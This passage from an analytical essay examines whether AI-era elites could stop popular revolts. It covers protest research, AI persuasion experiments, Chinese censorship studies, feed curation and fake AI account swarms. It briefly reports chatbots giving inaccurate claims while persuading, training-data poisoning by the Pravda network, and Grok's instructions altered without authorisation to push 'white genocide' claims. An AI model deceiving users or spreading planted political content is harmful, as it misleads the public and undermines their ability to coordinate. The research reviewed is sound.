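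By 2025 Chenoweth was putting more weight on what governments do. In the Harvard Magazine interview, Chenoweth said that defections were declining, especially among security forces. Rulers have trained their soldiers and police to resist siding with a crowd, purged officers of doubtful loyalty and sometimes left the worst repression to outsiders. They also share intelligence and methods. Thaler (2026), in *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment*, also points to greater powers of surveillance and repression, and to weaker foreign pressure over human rights. If defections bring governments down, the decline in defections may matter more than the smaller crowds.

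### The youth protests of 2025

In 2025, young people led a wave of protests in countries including Indonesia, Nepal, Morocco, Madagascar and Peru. Chenoweth and Cebul identify corruption as the main grievance. Nepalis shared pictures of politicians' children showing off luxury gifts, and Indonesians learned that members of parliament received a housing allowance many times the minimum wage. A year earlier, Bangladesh's government killed hundreds of protesters, and the outrage forced the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, to flee.

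Some protest movements in 2025 won quickly. Nepal's government fell after a crowd burned down the parliament building, and activists then helped choose an interim prime minister in an online poll. In Madagascar, the protests ended with an army coup that removed the president. Peru's president also fell, but protesters saw her successor as part of the same corrupt class and demanded that he leave office too. In Serbia, students and others protested for over a year after a railway station collapsed and killed more than a dozen people. The prime minister announced his resignation in January 2025, but President Aleksandar Vučić and his party were still in power at the end of the year.

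In other countries, governments used force to stay in power. Moroccan police arrested thousands, dozens of people died in Kenya, and a crackdown after Tanzania's election killed more than a thousand. Thaler also cites Iran, where the authorities responded to protests in early 2026 with mass repression.

These cases show that crowds can still remove a leader, sometimes within days, but that governments willing to kill can often stop them. Even when a leader falls, little may change. Bangladesh's next election produced a prime minister from the political establishment, and Chenoweth and Cebul cite research that found no link between youth participation in a campaign and lower youth unemployment in the following years. The usual definition counts a campaign as successful when the ruler goes, even if the protesters get little of what they wanted.

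### A quarter of the group can change a convention

An experiment can isolate the effect of one extra participant, which historical records cannot do. For *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two randomly chosen members of a group saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own choices and their partners', but every group soon settled on a single name.

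The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In five groups, confederates made up less than 25% of the group, and by the last round an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name. In the other five, confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and between 72% and 100% of the other players were using the new name by the end. In one pair of groups, the one that switched had just one more confederate than the one that didn't, much as one person's threshold made the difference in Granovetter's square.

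In the researchers' model, a quarter can win while three quarters still use the old name because each player picks the name that would have earned the most with recent partners. The players behaved as if they remembered about twelve partners. Suppose everyone except the confederates still uses the old name. If confederates are 15% of the group, they will be a majority of a player's last twelve partners only about 0.07% of the time. At 25%, this happens about 1.4% of the time, or roughly twenty times as often. Each player who switches then makes others more likely to meet a run of people using the new name. Below the tipping point, players who switch go back to the old name before enough others have joined them.

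Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal value. In their model, a larger minority is needed to change the behaviour of people with longer memories, though still less than half. Their result is evidence against earlier simulations in which 10% was enough. It does not conflict with the 3.5% figure, because most of the group in the experiment had to change its behaviour, whereas a government can fall while most people stay at home.

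Dissent is riskier in politics than in this game, where a player who tried the new name too early lost only a small payment. A dissident who speaks too early may be imprisoned. The confederates also couldn't be arrested and never gave up, whereas real activists sometimes do, partly because they can't see how close they are to succeeding. Centola said in *Scientific American*'s "The 25% Revolution" that a minority of 24% would see very little effect, and that people whose efforts falter tend to quit.

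### Good news about turnout can keep people at home

In *Protests as strategic games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked students in Hong Kong whether they planned to join an upcoming protest against the city's authoritarian drift. They also asked how many others the students thought would go, and rewarded accurate guesses. One day before the protest, they gave part of the sample truthful information about other people's plans, then asked again about expected turnout. Because they chose the recipients at random, they could attribute differences in attendance to changed beliefs about turnout.

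Students who learned that they had underestimated turnout became less likely to go, while those who learned that they had overestimated it became more likely to go. This is the opposite of what would happen if people joined because they expected a bigger crowd. *Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes?* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that protest decisions were "strategic substitutes", which means that one person's participation reduces another's reason to take part.

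This is the opposite of the regime-change game, where acting becomes more attractive as success becomes more likely. One explanation, following Olson's reasoning, is that a student who wants the protest to succeed and hears that many others are going may conclude that it can succeed without her. She may also take less pride in joining a large march than in being one of a brave few.

The experiment involved students in one city, before the harsh crackdown of 2019. When a march is fairly safe, a larger crowd adds little safety, so free riding can outweigh that benefit. Where police open fire, safety in numbers probably matters much more, and people may behave as Granovetter supposed. The finding undermines the common assumption that a movement always gains when people learn how many others will turn out, but it does not refute threshold models. If an organiser publishes a forecast of high turnout,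 it may reassure people who are afraid but also give others an excuse to stay home.

### Weak regimes attract large crowds

*The 3.5% fallacy* (2025), a post on the blog Politics Outdoors, raises the question of when so many people are able to protest nonviolently at all. If they can do so mainly when the government is already failing, large crowds are partly a result of its weakness, and an equally large crowd might achieve little against a strong government.

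In the regime-change game with a participation cost of 0.3 and signals accurate to within 0.1, people act if their signal of the regime's strength is below 0.74. Against a regime of strength 0.7, exactly 70% of the population acts, which is just enough to bring it down. Weaker regimes face crowds at least that large and fall, while stronger ones face smaller crowds and survive. A historian in that world would find that no regime had ever withstood 70% of its people. But if an organiser relied on this rule and somehow brought out 75% against a regime of strength 0.8, the regime would survive, because bringing it down takes 80%. The rule had held until then because crowds of that size formed only against regimes they could beat.

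Chenoweth disputes the idea that nonviolent movements win mainly against weak governments. Augusto Pinochet's Chile and Erich Honecker's East Germany both looked stable for years, and observers tend to call a regime weak only after it has fallen. Nonviolent campaigns also keep their advantage over violent ones when researchers account for the type of regime, its military capacity and its use of repression. This counters the claim that the defeated governments were visibly weak. It does less to rule out hidden weakness, such as a quarrel among generals, which protesters might sense but no dataset records. The data therefore support the claim that size helps, but they don't show how much of a large movement's success is due to its size.

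Every campaign on these lists also took place within one country or territory, with other governments outside it. Some of those governments sent aid, which more than tripled a campaign's chances, and others took in exiles. A group that controlled powerful AI across much of the world might leave its opponents with no friendly state to turn to, and those opponents would have to organise across languages and borders. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, 3.5% would be some 287 million, and no past campaign shows whether that proportion would be enough on such a scale.

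The regimes in the data also all depended on people to enforce their orders. When Serbians converged on Belgrade in 2000 to demand that Slobodan Milošević leave power, police ignored an order to fire, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd. Oil money may make such refusals rarer. Pinckney (2020), in *Curving the Resource Curse*, argues that oil and gas wealth should make it harder to mobilise the public, divide the elite and win over the security forces. Rulers can also bring in outsiders. Bahrain's government had help from Saudi troops, who were much less likely to have friends or relatives among the protesters.

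## Can AI persuasion stop people from wanting change?

Rulers depend less on loyal troops if few people want to overthrow them. In the regime-change game, propaganda can protect a regime by making its overthrow seem less valuable, which raises *t*, the participation cost relative to that value. If joining costs each person 30 and everyone values the overthrow at 100, *t* is 0.3 and a regime of strength 0.5 falls. If propaganda convinces everyone that the overthrow is worth only 50, *t* rises to 0.6 and the regime survives.

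A chatbot can answer each person's objections, whereas a propaganda poster or broadcast gives everyone the same argument. One company can also run a huge number of chatbot conversations at once.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 AI models on 76,977 British adults recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers told the chatbots to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. On average, the chatbots moved agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation. Chatting with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same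 model.

In these experiments, giving the models personal information about participants added less than half a point to their persuasive effect, though many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person's psychology. Telling models to supply facts and evidence helped more. Those models moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Drawing out a person's views before arguing, a technique that human canvassers use, was less effective than the simple instruction.

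Training also made models more persuasive. The researchers built a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would change a participant's mind most, then sent the participant that reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model from 2024. An elite would therefore find it hard to keep persuasive AI to itself, although it might keep the best training methods secret.

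The more persuasive versions were also less accurate. When researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. In the conditions that worked best, the models moved opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had started out opposed, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate. But the false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims and persuaded no better. Persuasion depended instead on the number of claims, and models that made more claims also made more mistakes.

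### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people who were good at persuasion. Its four experiments had 6,923 participants, again from Prolific, who did not know whether they were typing to a person or a machine. Three experiments used ten British policy questions. Some of the human persuaders were the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people. Others were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

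| Human persuaders | Points moved, compared with control | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific users | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours being coached with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

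Another test showed that the AI's lead came from how much it wrote. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters vanished. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt that their partner had lied.

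The final experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. But giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than joining or abandoning a revolt.

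Most of the change in opinion faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, 2,782 of the participants rated their opinions on the policy questions again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations. These results come from one or a few conversations. A government could repeat its message every week, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects would then add up or hold steady.

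### What an elite would do with cheap persuasion

An elite that could move public opinion would still have to decide in which direction. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that can pay to change people's minds and needs the support of at least half the public to enact a policy. Events determine which of two policies it wants in each period. It gains a benefit *H* when it gets that policy, and each further percentage point of opinion costs more to move than the last.

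Let *H* be 1, and let the cost of moving a share *x* of the public be *kx*². In a single period, or in the last one, the elite will not pay more than the policy is worth, so the most it will move is the *x* for which

*kx*² = 1, or *x* = 1/√*k*.

At *k* = 25, the limit is 20% of the public. If 35% support the policy, the elite must win over another 15%, which costs 25 × 0.15² = 0.56 and leaves a net gain of 0.44. If only 20% support it, the elite must win over another 30% at a cost of 2.25, so it gives up. If AI makes persuasion cheaper and *k* falls to 4, the limit rises to 50%, and the elite can just afford to win over half the public even when everybody starts out opposed.

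An elite that expects to rule for longer may go beyond these limits, because in the model opinion doesn't shift back once moved, and the elite keeps benefiting from the change. It can also save money by going slowly. Two steps of 15% cost 1.13 in total, half as much as a single step of 30%.

Kunievsky's main result is that a single elite prefers a divided public. Take *k* = 25 again, and suppose that 70% of people support the policy the elite wants this year. Next year there is an even chance that it will want the other policy, and moving 20% of the public would then cost it the full benefit of 1. If it does nothing now, it can expect to lose 0.5. If it lowers support by *x* this year, its expected cost over the two years is

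25*x*² + ½ × 25(0.2 − *x*)².

This is lowest, at 0.33, when *x* is about 0.067. The elite therefore pays to reduce support for its own current policy from 70% to about 63%, so that it can switch policies more cheaply later. If it makes the same calculation over many years, it moves opinion towards an even split, where a tiny shift is enough to give either side a majority. Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves opinion further from an even split, and that it moves opinion towards one faster when persuasion is cheaper.

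A rival can lead an elite to build agreement instead of division. Suppose two elites with opposite aims take turns in power, and each values getting its policy at 1. The first has 65% support for the policy it wants. If it leaves support there, the second can spend 0.56 to bring it down to half and get its own way. But if the first spends 0.06 to raise support to 70%, the second would have to spend 1 to overturn the majority, and so would gain nothing. The first elite then has an even chance of still wanting that policy next year and getting it, which is worth 0.5, more than the 0.06 it spent.

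That protection depends on persuasion taking a lot of resources. At *k* = 4, only a unanimous public would take too many resources for the rival to win over, and at lower values of *k*, no public would. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long contest, even rival elites let the public drift towards a 50–50 split once persuasion takes few enough resources.

Kunievsky's model does not include revolts, so it can't show how safe such an elite would be from one. It also assumes that opinions stay the same until somebody pays to change them. In the experiments, opinions drifted back within months, so an elite would have to keep paying. And persuading half the public to support a policy may be enough to win a vote but not to prevent an uprising. Many past governments fell even though only a few percent of the population marched at the peak. An elite that feared such a movement would have to win over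 the committed minority who might start it, and they are probably the hardest people to persuade. On the other hand, a population split over policy might find it harder to unite against its rulers.

### People have to listen first

Participants in the experiments had agreed to have a conversation and were paid for it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harder it is to start a conversation with people outside such experiments. It first compared a chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher, on the question of college fees for undocumented immigrants. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and by 5 points when measured about a month later. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as a human or as an AI.

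The researchers then advertised on Meta's platforms and offered people a dollar to talk to the chatbot. Of 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (fewer than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. The researchers estimated that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes.

One estimate is that chatbot persuasion costs $48 to $74 per vote, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign advertisements. The $100 figure is shaky because it assumes that a real advertisement is only 1% as effective as the same video shown in a survey, which was the lowest guess among 12 experts. At their median guess of 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per vote. Newer models may narrow the gap, since *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven recent ones shifted attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements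 did. But even a more persuasive chatbot can't influence people who don't open the chat.

An AI company's leaders would have less trouble finding an audience. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever builds the models can decide which positions they argue for. But most of those conversations may not be about politics, and people can walk away from a long political argument. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (Nyhan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which had not been peer reviewed, predicts that most people will keep following little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve.

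Russia's campaign during the 2016 American election is the best-known attempt to influence people who had not asked to be persuaded. Employees of the Internet Research Agency, which had close links to the Russian government, posed as Americans on social media. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) matched repeated surveys of 1,496 American users to the posts in their feeds. It estimated that 32 million Americans might have seen at least one Russian post on Twitter, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. Strong Republicans, who mostly would have voted for Donald Trump anyway, saw about nine times as many of these posts as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations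 and 35 from politicians.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in people's opinions or votes. They estimated that exposure lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, but the margin of error included zero. The study is observational and covers only Twitter, so it can't rule out every effect, but it makes a large one unlikely.

The Russian example is less reassuring about what an elite with powerful AI could do. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that cost and speed limited the Russians' human staff, while AI-run accounts could work around the clock, learn from each response and fake wide agreement. Control of the platform would probably matter even more. The Russians had to compete with 141 other political posts a day, which an elite running the platform could remove.

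### An opinion and a grievance

AI can also argue people out of false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that conversations with a chatbot weakened belief in conspiracy theories, and they followed participants for two months. Boissin and colleagues reported in 2025 that such conversations still worked when the AI was presented as a human expert. A chatbot that rulers did not control might help citizens recognize official lies. But in 2026 Costello and colleagues reported that AI models could also talk people into believing conspiracy theories.

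People are probably harder to mislead about their own lives than about distant events. A clerk who has lost her job to a machine knows that her wages have stopped, and a chatbot is unlikely to convince her otherwise. The youth protests of 2025 likewise drew on corruption that people could see. The experiments mostly concerned national policies, which many people know only from a distance. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew the issue well (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). This is at most a hint that experience protects people, since nobody in these studies tried to convince participants that a hardship they were living through wasn't real.

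Persuasion could still change how the clerk responds to losing her job. She might come to believe that a foreign country was to blame, or that the opposition would stop the benefit payments she now lives on. Either belief would make overthrowing the government seem less worthwhile, even if she stayed as poor and angry as before. But her rulers would have to maintain that belief while she saw from her empty bank account every month that something was wrong.

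An elite made rich by AI might be able to give everyone an income, and some people would then have less reason to want change, whatever they had read. Others would still mind having no say in how they were governed. The experiments show that AI can shift many people's opinions on a policy for a while, if they will listen, but they give no evidence that it can make people content with a life they have good reason to dislike.

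## Can people still learn that others would join them?

A clerk who blames her rulers for the loss of her job can do little about it alone. She has to learn that other people would act too, and they have to learn the same about her. Even if an elite failed to change what people want, it could keep them quiet by controlling what they learn about each other.

### Why a shared opinion is not enough

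Suppose somebody pushes a leaflet through every door in a town at night, accusing the mayor of stealing the hospital's money. By breakfast every household knows about the accusation, but none can tell whether the neighbours got a leaflet too, so anyone who goes to the town hall to protest may end up alone. If somebody instead reads the leaflet aloud in the market square at noon, the townspeople learn nothing more about the mayor. But the accusation becomes common knowledge among them, because each listener can see who else is listening and knows that those people can see her.

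In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argued that public ceremonies help people act together because everyone present sees that the others are seeing and hearing the same thing. Sitting in an inward-facing circle works especially well because each person can see everyone else's face.

A million private feeds can carry a complaint to more people than any crowded square, but those people can't see what is on one another's screens. A counter showing that two million people have watched a video partly makes up for this, if viewers trust the number. Chatbot conversations don't usually come with a counter. If a million people each ask a chatbot whether the government is corrupt, and it tells each of them yes, each may suppose that hardly anyone else has asked.

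### What Chinese censors removed

Censors in China have treated gatherings as a greater threat than complaints. The main evidence comes from *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013). During the first half of 2011, the researchers' software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors, who worked mostly by hand, could get to them. It then checked repeatedly whether each post was still there. The researchers chose 85 topics, ranging from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, and analysed 127,283 of about 3.7 million posts.

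Censors removed about 13% of all posts, usually within a day. A topic's political sensitivity was a poor guide to what they removed. They deleted 24% of posts on the topics the researchers had rated most sensitive and 16% of posts on the least sensitive ones.

Events explained the pattern much better. The researchers found 87 sudden surges in posts on a topic and traced each to an event. They classed an event as having collective action potential if it involved a protest or a crowd, concerned someone who had organised one before, or stirred the kind of nationalism that had previously led to protests. For each surge, they compared the share of posts removed with the share removed on the same topic at other times. On average, the share removed rose by 27 percentage points during surges about collective action, but fell by 1 point during those about government policy and by 4 points during those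 about other news.

Some of the deleted posts had nothing to do with the government. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation set off a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province, and censors removed many of the posts about it. On a local site, they also deleted messages supporting Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner who had founded an organisation with more than 400 members and had the central government's support. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* (2013) quotes King and colleagues' summary that "the Chinese people are individually free but collectively in chains." They concluded that censors aimed to break up any group that formed outside the government's control, whatever it thought of the government.

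This first study could not include posts that websites had stopped before publication, so the researchers ran an experiment (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014, *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*). They opened accounts on 100 sites, wrote 1,200 posts by hand and randomly assigned them to accounts. Some posts were about four current events with collective action potential, such as a village protest over farmland that officials had taken for a golf course. Others were about government policies and scandals. Writing about one of the four events raised the chance of censorship by 20 to 40 percentage points. Whether a post supported or attacked the government made no clear difference, even if it named a leader.

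Rulers have a reason to tolerate complaints, which help them find and replace corrupt or incompetent local officials before anger spreads. In terms of the regime-change game, a government that does this lets people learn about its faults but tries to stop them from learning who would act against it.

Other researchers dispute how much criticism the censors tolerated. *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* points out that many of the posts in the 2013 study coincided with official campaigns that invited comments on policy proposals, and criticism may be safer when the government has asked for it. The experiment partly answers this objection, because it also included critical posts about a stock market crash and the investigation of a provincial vice governor. *Dilemma of Criticism* accepts that the evidence for the collective action theory is strong, but argues that the theory can't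 explain every decision to censor. Neither study by King and colleagues measured what people left unwritten for fear of arrest. Both are more than a decade old, so they can't show what the censors allow now.

The experiment also showed that much of this work still needed people. Automatic filters held back 40% of the submitted posts for review, and 63% of those never appeared. But the filters searched for keywords and were bad at picking out posts about collective action, so human censors had to correct their mistakes. An employee of a forum-software company advised the researchers to hire two or three censors for every 50,000 users, and they used this ratio to estimate that Chinese internet companies employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors. Those censors had to read posts mentioning the town of Zengcheng to separate the ones about its protests from the ones about its lychee harvest. Language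 models can now make such distinctions in a moment. An elite that used them would need fewer censors and have less to fear from censors who sympathised with the posts they were deleting.

Deletion also leaves traces that readers can notice. Chinese sites, for example, put up notices where posts had been removed. A system that ranks posts can instead push one so far down that hardly anyone sees it, without leaving a visible gap.

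### Could protest fade without any censors?

Ova argues that personalised media can keep a population quiet even if nobody intends it. When a country had one television channel and one main square, people got public signals and knew that others had seen them too. Now each person gets a private signal, a feed that software has assembled for her. If it is full of angry posts, the country may be angry, or the software may have learned that she likes angry posts. Even if she correctly guesses that the country is angry, she knows that other people have the same doubt about their own feeds.

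Ova assumes that, in such a country, no public signal reveals how widespread discontent is, so it can never become common knowledge that enough people are ready to attack the regime. With only private signals, the game has a single outcome, which Ova describes as one where nobody attacks unless the regime is extremely weak. A million people could therefore hold the same grievance indefinitely without acting on it together.

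That conclusion goes too far even within the model, where a fairly strong regime can still fall under private signals if protesting takes little effort or risk. The assumption is also doubtful, because posts go viral and newspapers report that they have. Ova acknowledges that a crowd is itself a public signal and that feeds can make individual acts of protest more visible than before, but says feeds hide how many other people are seeing the same thing.

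Recent protests are also hard to reconcile with the theory. Between 2019 and 2024, huge crowds gathered in Hong Kong, Chile, Lebanon, Iraq, Sri Lanka and Bangladesh, where many people already had personalised feeds. Ova replies that protesters used physical squares to recreate a public signal, and that governments fell only in Sri Lanka and Bangladesh, where the rulers could not buy off the public with money or reforms. But Ova set the criteria for this inability after the outcomes were known, and Lebanon met them all without a change of regime. These cases show that people with personalised feeds can still start a protest, but not whether more protests would have started without such feeds.

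### What happened when more people got connected

Two studies of earlier technologies found that better communication led to more protest. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) examined the wave of protests in Russia in 2011. Cities where the social network VK was popular probably differed in other ways from cities where it wasn't, so the study used the fact that VK had a head start in the home cities of its founder's fellow students. It compared those cities with the home cities of people who had attended the same university several years earlier or later.

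Enikolopov and colleagues estimated that a 10% increase in VK's reach raised the probability of a protest by 4.6% and the number of protesters by 19%. The exact figures warrant some caution because the article has an *Online Corrigendum*. VK seems to have helped people coordinate more than it spread criticism, since support for the government rose where the network was more popular. Cities whose users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests. This finding fits Ova's worry best, because people on different networks may be equally well connected and still unable to see each other.

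*Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2020) studied mobile phone coverage and protest across Africa from 1998 to 2012. Coverage increased protest, but only during economic downturns, when people had more to complain about and less to lose by taking time to protest. Phones apparently helped people act on grievances they already had. People with coverage also responded more strongly to the state of the economy and to whether their neighbours were protesting.

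Ova replies that both studies measured connectivity, which makes it easier to reach other people, whereas the theory is about curation, in which software chooses what each person sees. The distinction is fair, since a phone call from a cousin doesn't pass through a ranking system. But it also means that Ova's claim remains untested, and Ova accepts that only evidence can settle whether the gain from connectivity outweighs the loss from curation. An elite that controlled the software could shift that balance by changing what people see.

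### Four ways to distort the count

In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 25 are ready to act if they believe that at least 20 are ready, and the other 75 will stay at home whatever happens. If the 25 knew their own number, all of them would act. But their feeds make it look as if only 10 people are ready, so nobody acts. The feeds have prevented action without changing anyone's mind about the government and without the police arresting anyone.

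The owner of the feeds could produce that 10% by hiding posts by the willing. Suppose everyone posts equally often and people judge how many others are willing from the posts they see. If the software hides two out of every three posts by the willing, people see about 8 of them for every 75 posts by others, so the willing appear to make up 10% of the town. Hiding slightly more than a quarter of the posts by the willing would still be enough to keep everybody at home, because it would bring their apparent share just below 20%. A user would probably not notice missing one in four of a friend's posts.

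An outsider without control of the feeds could instead fake opposition to the movement, creating a false impression of agreement called synthetic consensus. If 150 machine-run accounts posted in support of the government, the 25 willing people would appear to be 10% of 250 residents. Only 26 such accounts would be needed to push their share below 20%.

Faking support can also do damage by making people doubt real supporters. Suppose 25 machine-run accounts join the movement online and are then exposed. Half of the 50 accounts calling for protest are real, but people may now believe that only a fifth are. They would then count 10 genuine supporters and 75 other residents, which puts support at about 12%. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome exposure because it spreads as much confusion as a successful deception. They also warn that people could discredit real users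 by accusing them of being bots.

The last method is to cast doubt on genuine footage. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a crowd at an airport near Detroit. Thousands of people had been there, and news agencies had photographed them. People in the crowd knew the claim was false, but people far away had to decide whom to trust. The better AI becomes at making realistic video, the more plausible such claims will sound. Pictures of a large march would then be much less likely to persuade people in other cities that many others support the movement.

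Correcting the figure in private might not undo the damage. If a trusted pollster wrote to each of the 25 with the true figure, a cautious person might still stay home, fearing that the other 24 had not received the letter.

People are less gullible than in the example. They also talk to colleagues and overhear conversations on the bus, and those who know that the feed hides dissent can adjust for it, although they have to guess by how much. The distortion can also work against a government. In the model by Lukyanov and Makhmudova, the opposition can make the regime look weaker than it is. When the regime is about to fall, the opposition puts effort into this, while the regime spends nothing on propaganda because it has almost nothing left to gain by surviving. The opposition can only do this if its messages reach people's screens.

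Exaggerating how many people are ready is also risky. If only 15 people in the town were ready but their feeds showed 30, all 15 would turn out and find that there were too few of them. Next time, they might not believe an accurate count.

### How close are machine-run swarms?

Fake accounts used to need people to run them. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that keep the same identities over time, remember past exchanges and pursue a common goal with little human supervision. The agents vary what they write, adapt to replies and can work across several platforms. Older bots were often detectable because they posted the same text at the same time, which these agents could avoid.

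A swarm of AI agents could start the same claim in many separate communities, so that a reader who saw it among both football fans and churchgoers would think many people believed it. People reasonably give more weight to ten independent opinions than to one, but these opinions would all come from the same swarm. The agents could also harass a dissident until she stopped posting, and others would then no longer see that she was willing to resist. Schroeder and colleagues think people who no longer trust open platforms may retreat into private groups or pay attention only to well-known accounts. A private group may be a better place to talk, but its members can't see how many people in the rest of the country agree with them.

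Most of this is projection. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) reports no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. It predicts that people will keep directing such campaigns for a while, using AI to translate messages and produce many variations of them. The operators of one state-backed campaign already published more articles when they adopted AI, and readers in a survey experiment found the articles no less credible. Small models on ordinary computers can also write short political posts in the voice of an invented person, but nobody has tested how well the models would work in a real campaign.

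Producing messages also doesn't necessarily change what people do. The Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or votes, and no study has yet shown that a swarm kept people away from a protest. Keeping people away may be easier than changing their opinions, since a swarm would only have to make them unsure whether others would join, but this has not been shown.

In many countries, a swarm would not reach most people directly. In 2025, only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet, compared with 74% worldwide, and radio is still the most widely used source of news in the 38 African countries surveyed by the pollster Afrobarometer. But the people who are online include journalists and politicians. If they treat social media as a guide to public opinion, they may pass on a synthetic consensus to listeners who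 never saw the original posts. A claim repeated on the radio is also much closer to a public signal than one in a private feed.

### When a chatbot answers the question

Some people now ask a chatbot for news instead of searching for it. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2025, which covered 48 countries and territories, found that 7% of people, and 15% of those under 25, said they used chatbots for news each week. The figures have probably risen since. But in 2025 chatbots were a minor source of news compared with television and social media, so controlling them alone would not have hidden a protest from many people.

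A chatbot can hide a past protest from its users by refusing to talk about it. When The Guardian tested the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, it declined to explain what happened at Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989 or what Hong Kong's Umbrella Revolution was. Both involved mass protests, and people who have never heard of earlier protests may find it harder to imagine that their neighbours would join one. Users can at least tell from a refusal that something is being hidden, but they couldn't tell that from a fluent answer that left out the crowds.

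Outsiders can also try to influence a chatbot through the text it learns from. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They infer that the articles are mainly meant to be collected as training data for AI models. If so, false stories could end up in models whose developers never intended to spread them.

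Tests have given different results on how well this works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about false claims the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that only 5% of the answers in their test repeated Russian disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. This happened mainly when there was little reliable information on a question, so they attributed it more to gaps in the available information than to successful manipulation. There may be such a gap in the first days of a protest, especially if the government has kept journalists away.

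The owner of a chatbot can change its answers more directly, by rewriting its instructions or retraining it. In July 2025 a user asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Grok named misinformation and disinformation. Musk called this answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The New York Times later reported that the next version named low birth rates instead.

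Someone may be able to change what a chatbot tells people without its owner's approval. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation, and began to publish those instructions.

Both cases show that a few people can, within a day, change what a chatbot tells millions of others about politics, though neither case concerned protest. The public found out quickly because Grok posts many of its answers on the social network X, where anyone can read and compare them. Users of a private chatbot would notice a similar change only if they had some reason to suspect one and then compared their conversations.

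## Can AI surveillance stop a movement before it grows?

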